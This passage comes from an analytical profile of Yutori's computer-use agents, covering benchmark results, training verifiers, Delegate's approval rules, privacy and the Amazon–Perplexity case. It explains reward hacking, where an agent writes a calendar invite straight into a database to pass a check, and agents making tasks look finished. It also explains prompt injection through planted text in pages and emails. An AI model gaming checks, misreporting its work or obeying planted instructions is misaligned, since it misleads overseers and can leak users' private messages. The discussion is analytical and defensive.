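A check like this confirms that the agent set the filters correctly, but it doesn't confirm that the agent then reported the right rent. n1.5 complicates the check because it can run JavaScript and so can read the page's address. Batra did not explain on the podcast how Yutori deals with this.

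He presented the trick as an alternative to building copies of websites, but Yutori's results for n1 show that a good copy can teach skills that carry over to the real site. During reinforcement learning, n1 trained on Noodle Flights, an imitation of Google Flights made by the testing company Halluminate, and never on Google Flights itself. It improved by similar amounts on both. This evidence comes from only one flight-search site, so it doesn't settle whether copies work as well in general.

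### Agents that help to make their own training

For n2, Yutori generated more than 10,000 tasks across hundreds of applications in about two months, with agents doing much of the work. Agents first explore an application to learn what it can do, so the tasks do not depend on guesses or a manual. Yutori then creates a verifier for each task. Some verifiers are programs that query a database or confirm that a calendar invitation exists, and others are language models that apply a written list of criteria. Both kinds check the final state of the computer and ignore the agent's account of what it did.

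Other agents then attempt the tasks, which exposes faults in the verifiers. A verifier may accept wrong work (a false pass) or reject correct work (a false failure). Yutori also looks for reward hacks, where the outcome is right but the agent reached it in an unintended way. For example, an agent asked to schedule a meeting in a calendar application might use the command line to write the invitation into the application's database. The program that checks for an invitation would find one, so the agent would pass without learning to use the calendar application.

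Yutori turns each fault into a test case and revises the task or the verifier, or fixes the mock application if it has a bug. After training, it studies the new model's failures to design the next round. It uses tasks the model has mastered as examples for supervised fine-tuning and moves reinforcement learning to harder ones.

This procedure is sensible, especially for a model with command-line access, which has many more ways to cheat than one that can only click. Yutori has not said how many false passes or hacks it found, or how many remained. Agents are also likely to miss loopholes that only a more capable successor would find, so Yutori would need to repeat the search for each new model.

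### Results on websites

Online-Mind2Web consists of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Either a person or a language model called WebJudge reviews each trajectory, and the choice affects both scores and rankings. n1 scored 78.7% with Halluminate's human reviewers but 64.7% with WebJudge. Claude 4.5 scored below OpenAI's Operator agent under human review and slightly above it under WebJudge.

Yutori first measured n1.5 at 94.5%. The Ohio State University group that created the benchmark then evaluated it with Careerflow Human Data Labs and measured 97.3%, or eight failures in 300 tasks. This outside check makes the score strong evidence of n1.5's performance, but it is weaker evidence of a lead, because the runners-up on the official human-reviewed ranking, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use at 69.0% and Operator at 61.3%, are both models from 2025. OpenAI reported 92.8% for the newer GPT-5.4 under automatic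 evaluation, without disclosing its method. Yutori measured Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 90.2% under the official guidelines. Batra thinks the field should retire the benchmark and build a harder one.

An earlier test inside Scouts suggests how much such gaps can shrink in practice. On Online-Mind2Web, n1 had scored 78.7% under human review, compared with 55.0% for Claude 4.5, although the Claude figure came from Google. When the data company Encord had people compare the two agents' results on Scouts tasks, they preferred n1's only 53.4% of the time.

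Navi-Bench, which Yutori built with Halluminate, began as 100 tasks on five real sites, including OpenTable and Google Flights. Its dates update automatically, so no task involves a past date. Yutori trained n1 on a larger set of very similar tasks, using the same kind of verifier. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1* (2026) reports that by March 2026 n1 scored 91% on Navi-Bench, compared with 88% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.4.

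In May Yutori added five sites to the benchmark. n1's score fell 19 points to 72.0%, while Opus 4.6 lost 4.5 points and GPT-5.4 lost 10. The new tasks were harder for all three models, but n1's larger fall suggests that it was partly overfitted to the original sites. n1.5 scored 88.0% on the expanded set, ahead of Opus 4.6 at 83.5%, Opus 4.7 at 80.5% and GPT-5.5 at 75.0%. Yutori ran these comparisons on its own benchmark, and Batra has described n1.5's lead in accuracy over Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as within statistical noise.

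Batra puts more weight on speed and cost. In Yutori's tests, n1 took an average of 3.6 seconds per step, compared with 8.1 for Claude 4.5 Opus. He told Chain of Thought that n1.5 was two to three times faster than the frontier models and four to five times cheaper. By the figures in his talk, 80 cents a task against $2.30, n1.5 was closer to three times cheaper.

### Results on whole computers

OSWorld 2.0 is a much harder test. It has 108 long jobs, such as filing a reimbursement claim or filling in a visa form, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. Each job has about 27 checkpoints. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints an agent passes, and the binary score counts only the jobs where it passes all of them.

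Yutori reported a partial score of 65.2% for n2 at $1.46 a task. In Yutori's own launch table, Claude Opus 5 leads the OSWorld 2.0 column with 70.6% and Claude Fable 5 is next with 66.1%, which put n2 third. By 3 September it was sixth on Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results and records who ran each test, listed further systems above n2's score by late November:

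| System | Partial score | Binary score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular, a co-author of the benchmark |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not listed | OpenAI, on the offline tasks only |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | not listed | OpenAI, on the offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | not listed | Google, best of three runs on the offline tasks |
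| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| Navigator n2 | 65.2% | not published | Yutori |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |

The companies used different versions of the benchmark, so differences of a few points mean little. Steel.dev had no scores yet for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November.

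The binary scores are less encouraging for anyone who wants to hand over a whole job. Systems with partial scores close to n2's fully complete between a quarter and a third of the jobs, and n2 probably does about the same. n2 also needs many steps to do well. With a limit of 150 steps, it scored 45.5%, slightly below GPT-5.5, and it beat GPT-5.5 only with a limit of 300 or more.

n2's access to code may help it too. The official baselines typically rely on the screen alone, as *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) points out, so a model that also uses the command line has an advantage over them. On WeaveBench, whose 114 tasks require both, Yutori reports 70.3% for n2 against 49.9% for GPT-5.5.

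n2 stands out on cost. Simular's agent costs $15.70 a task. In the benchmark's own evaluation, a run of GPT-5.5 cost about $2,750, or roughly $25 a task, for a partial score of 49.5%. n2 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens. Anthropic's newest frontier model costs $8 and $40, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), though a stronger model may need fewer tokens to finish the same job.

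## Delegate: handing over actions, human control and competition (from April 2026)

Yutori released Delegate on 23 April 2026 as an agent that takes over whole errands, including ones that change something in the world. Most of the technology behind it came from a 1 April update to Scouts, described in Yutori's changelog, that let agents log in to websites and connect to apps such as Gmail, Slack and Notion.

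A user can hand over a task in the iOS app, by forwarding an email, or by tagging the agent in Slack. In one example from Yutori's *Why cowork when you can delegate?*, the user asks Delegate to find customers who have been inactive for 30 days and draft a check-in email to each account owner. Delegate should then watch for replies, draft a meeting invitation for anyone who responds well, and keep a dashboard up to date. A job like this takes days, so Delegate schedules its own follow-ups. Das wrote on Messina's *Yutori Delegate*, the Product Hunt launch page, that when the agent gets stuck, it tells the user what it tried and what it needs.

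In a demonstration for SiliconANGLE's *Yutori launches Delegate to turn AI agents into proactive web workers* (2026), Parikh typed in her whole day's thoughts and chores in no particular order. Delegate could not do all of them. It sorted them into those it could handle right away, those for which it needed more access and those it would research first.

The slogan "Why cowork when you can delegate?" seems aimed at Claude Cowork, Anthropic's rival product. Yutori argues that other assistants leave people "micromanaging", because they still have to supply the context and decide when each step starts and stops. With Delegate, users are supposed to hand over the judgement along with the task. Das admitted on the launch page that this "asks for a different kind of giving up control" and takes some getting used to.

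In a guest article for the newsletter Forward Future, Das compared the change to the one in programming, where autocomplete gave way to agents that write code, run the tests and try again. But a programmer can test a change before releasing it and can usually reverse it afterwards, while there is no similar way to test an email to an unhappy client.

### Passwords, data and payments

Delegate accesses a user's accounts in two ways. Connectors use OAuth, a standard that lets a service such as Google give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. Yutori's briefing for company administrators, *Letting your team delegate to AI*, states that these permissions are read-only by default and that users can revoke them. For other websites, Delegate uses Yutori Local, a desktop app that ran only on macOS at launch. The user logs in to a site through the app's browser, and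 the agent later reuses that session. Das told SiliconANGLE that Yutori made Yutori Local a desktop app so that "credentials never leave someone's device".

However, under Yutori's *Privacy Policy* (2026), material that the agent reads through Yutori Local, including pages behind a login, may go to Yutori's servers. Yutori also shares personal information with the outside AI providers it uses to run its products.

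Keeping the password on the laptop doesn't limit what the agent can do, either. An agent using a browser logged in to Gmail can send any message the user can, whereas Google will refuse to send one through a read-only connection. Batra told Chain of Thought that ordinary users won't care whether an agent works through a browser or an API, as long as it answers messages and books things. He is probably right about that, but here the choice determines which mistakes the agent can make.

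Yutori promises that Delegate never trains on customers' data. Batra told Chain of Thought that the trajectories Yutori's agents produce across so many websites give the company "unique leverage", but he was talking about Scouts and the API, so both statements can be true. Yutori does not appear to have explained which data it may train on when someone uses Scouts and Delegate together.

The company also advertises an audit of its data security under the SOC 2 standard, but it is inconsistent about which type. It claims Type II in the changelog, but only Type I on the product page, in the administrators' briefing and in the privacy policy. Type I examines the design of the safeguards on a single date and Type II tests whether they worked over a period of months, but neither assesses the agent's decisions.

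Payments are the least documented part. Yutori advertises that its agents can buy things, but neither the product page nor the administrators' briefing mentions a spending limit or explains how the agent enters card details. Neither includes an offer to reimburse customers for wrong purchases. People accept Yutori's terms when they sign up, so those terms, along with consumer law and the shop's refund policy, would determine who pays for a non-refundable ticket booked for the wrong date.

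### When the agent asks first

In his October 2025 Stack Overflow interview, Batra had described how a Scout would move from reading to acting. It would find the tennis slot its user wanted and ask, "Do you want us to just buy it for you?" He called this "an escalation of trust" and added that the user was still in control.

Yutori's rule for Delegate is looser. Yutori promises that the agent "always asks before acting on anything sensitive", but the product page doesn't define "sensitive". In proactive mode, as the administrators' briefing calls it, the agent acts alone if it is confident and the action is low-risk. Otherwise it drafts the action and asks. Users can choose a different level of autonomy, and at the strictest level the agent only plans until it gets permission. The agent also logs each action with the time and the app.

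Proactive mode depends on the agent detecting when it might be wrong. Suppose it takes 1,000 actions, of which 50 would be mistakes, and asks the user to approve 200 of them, including 40 of the mistakes. If the user reads every request carefully, only the 10 mistakes it didn't ask about go through, but if the user has grown used to clicking "approve" and catches only half of the 40, 30 go through. Asking more often would catch more of the errors the agent is confident about, but the user would have to go back to the micromanaging that Yutori wants to spare them.

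Yutori does not appear to have published figures of this kind, or a success rate, for Delegate. The company's own chief of staff approves most messages before the agent sends them, according to an unsigned summary in The Executive Brief, *Kristi Edleson uses an AI chief of staff at Yutori*. This is weak evidence, but a cautious user would do the same.

Batra has given few specifics about oversight. He wants agents to ask before they buy and to practise risky actions in sandboxes first, and he told Stack Overflow that the order in which to introduce write actions is "a product decision". He has not said publicly which actions should always need approval, whether a user's standing permission should expire, or who should be responsible for a mistake. He does not appear to have discussed Delegate's approval rules.

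Batra has been more specific about a different risk, that users will break their own agents. OpenClaw is an agent that people run themselves and can alter by talking to it. Batra told Chain of Thought that it was in some sense the biggest innovation of the past year, and he praised its memory and its ability to schedule itself. But he warned that an unsophisticated user who keeps asking for changes will eventually break it, and may then need a second agent to diagnose the problem. He suggested that reinstalling it and importing the old memories might fix it. He didn't discuss what the agent might do to users' accounts while it was still working.

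### Hidden instructions and cheating

An agent that takes instructions in ordinary language has a further problem. The model receives the user's request together with the text of webpages and emails, which is also in ordinary language, and it can treat that text as instructions. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants an instruction for agents in a product review or an email, such as one to forward the user's messages to a stranger. Researchers have repeatedly got agents to follow such instructions in tests, and no developer has shown a defence that always works.

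Delegate is exposed to this because it reads text from strangers, has access to private accounts and can send messages. Yutori's move from screenshots towards code may have slightly increased the exposure, because Navigator n1.5 can read the DOM, including text that a page's styling hides from a model that sees only the screen. Approval helps if the agent recognises the planted request as sensitive and the user notices something odd in the draft.

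Even without an attacker, an agent can make a task look finished when it hasn't done it properly. This is especially awkward for Delegate, because customers are meant to hand over work and forget about it, and unless they go through the log, they may have only the agent's own report of what it did. When training Navigator n2, Yutori guards against this by checking the final state of the computer instead of relying on the agent's report.

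### Batra on openness

Batra does not think that fear of misuse is a good reason to keep AI research secret. When Bronsdon asked him about Chinese open-weight models, he recalled that FAIR had published its work for years, including PyTorch, the software library that much of the industry now uses to train its models. He said that he was generally optimistic about technology, that "security through obscurity has never been a good strategy," and that people should be "extremely skeptical" of bringing concerns about the future into decisions about sharing knowledge.

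The phrase comes from computer security, where people use it to criticize systems that are safe only as long as nobody knows how they work. If engineers publish the design of a lock or a cipher, outsiders can find its faults and the makers can fix them. This is a good argument for publishing research methods and safety test results.

It works less well for a model's weights. Even in cryptography, people publish the cipher but keep the key secret, and publishing weights gives everyone a copy of the capability itself. If someone later finds a dangerous use for it, the developer can't recall the copies or force their owners to install a fix, and anyone with modest computing resources can train away the model's refusals. A company that serves a model from its own computers can at least cut off a customer who abuses it.

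Withholding a mid-sized model achieves little when similar ones are already available, and outside researchers can study an open model far more closely than one behind an API. The argument against open release is strongest for the most capable systems. Batra did not say whether he would withhold those, and he did not name any proposal he opposed.

He also has a commercial interest in the answer. Yutori built Navigator n1 on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, and Batra acknowledged that strong open models make "a certain kind of startup possible". Anyone can retrain open weights, which is why Yutori could turn a general model into a web agent and also why safeguards on open weights don't last. Yutori has not followed FAIR's example with its own models. Its list of developer resources includes source code for its connecting software but no model weights.

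### Website owners and the Amazon case

Agents that shop for people also need shopping sites to allow them access. Agents add to a site's traffic without looking at its advertisements, but Batra told Stack Overflow that a site could think of such a visitor as "a buyer's agent", acting for someone seriously interested in what it offers. The agent might pay for access in some cases, and the site might pay to attract the agent in others.

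The second arrangement undermines the analogy because a buyer's agent who takes money from sellers has a conflict of interest. If the payments affected which shops the agent visited, they would work much like the advertising that Batra hopes subscriptions will replace.

Amazon is arguing the owners' side in court. In March 2026 it won an order barring the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, overturned the order on 4 August (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Comet runs on the shopper's computer and loads Amazon's pages as any browser would. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next.

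Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, which applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the assistant is a tool, so the shopper is the one accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under California's equivalent law failed for the same reason. The court also said a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

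Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the lower court, where Amazon has filed an amended complaint (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 21 September 2026). Amazon now alleges that something Perplexity told the appeals court is contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If that statement was about how the assistant reaches Amazon, the allegation could matter a great deal, because the ruling rested on that description.

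The outcome so far favors Batra's view that an agent's visit is really its user's visit, but it protects only some of Yutori's products. He had told Stack Overflow that an agent in a remote browser differs "functionally" from a person at a laptop, though not in intention. The court looked closely at how the agent functions. Yutori Local resembles Comet in that its browser runs on the customer's device. Scouts and the Navigator API use browsers on remote machines, which the judges' reasoning doesn't clearly cover.

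Amazon can still enforce its terms of service, and it can block agents by technical means, as it has done to Meta's Muse. It evidently expects customers to tolerate such barriers, at least for now, though Batra predicted in 2025 that they would not do so for long.

### The race with larger companies

When Scouts came out in June 2025, Batra told Goldman that it was "still early" for AI agents. He said of Yutori, "I think we still have a shot", even though companies such as OpenAI might be pursuing the same idea.

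He told Stack Overflow that a startup might win because large companies move slowly. They have customers to serve and an existing product to protect, he said, so a fundamental rethink would immediately reduce their revenue. Middle managers also tend to improve their own part of the business at the expense of the whole. Parikh made a similar point to Goldman, drawing on her time at Meta.

This describes Google and Amazon quite well, because both earn money when people look at pages. It describes OpenAI and Anthropic badly. They sell subscriptions and access to models, and they lose nothing if people stop browsing. Batra's own experience with Scouts is evidence against his theory too. He told Chain of Thought that running research on a schedule had been Yutori's clear differentiator for a while, and "then obviously got copied at a bunch of places". (OpenAI had in fact added scheduled tasks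 to ChatGPT in January 2025, before Scouts existed, though these did far less browsing.)

Yutori's remaining bet is on specialisation. Batra argues that each kind of digital work imposes its own constraints. A voice agent has about a tenth of a second to reply before the pause feels unnatural, while a model doing mathematics has no such time limit. An agent operating a screen has to look and act repeatedly, so each look must be quick and cheap. He also expects demand for small models to grow as companies find they have spent a year's AI budget in a month, and as people want private data to stay on their own devices.

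Large companies also compete in this niche. SiliconANGLE compared Yutori Local to Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Atlas, and by late November the newest models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had entered on OSWorld 2.0 all scored above n2. Specialisation has therefore not given Yutori a lasting lead in accuracy. Yutori still advertises n1.5 by comparing it with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which their makers have since replaced. Yutori's price advantage is larger and has lasted longer.

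The value of a cheaper model depends on how much its failures cost. By Batra's figures for web tasks, n1.5 saves about $1.50 a task over a frontier model. When a failed task costs the user $25 in time spent fixing it, that saving disappears if the frontier model succeeds six percentage points more often. The cheaper model is the obvious choice for a price check that runs thousands of times and harms nobody when it fails. For the errands that Yutori wants people to hand to Delegate, reliability is worth more than the saving. Yutori may already be acting on this, since it uses outside AI providers and Delegate does not have to run on Navigator alone.

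The same reasoning suggests Yutori could do well as a supplier. It lists Meta and Samsung among the companies whose AI teams use its API, even though Meta has its own agent.

Small models have also not yet brought the privacy Batra expects from them. At four bits per parameter, n2's 27 billion parameters would take up about 13.5 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold, but Yutori Local still sends page contents to the company's servers.

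Delegate also depends on companies that compete with it. Google runs the email and calendar services that many customers will connect first and sets the rules for apps that read them. On Delegate's launch page, one user reported that they couldn't sign in to Gmail through Yutori's desktop app because Google warned that the browser might not be secure.
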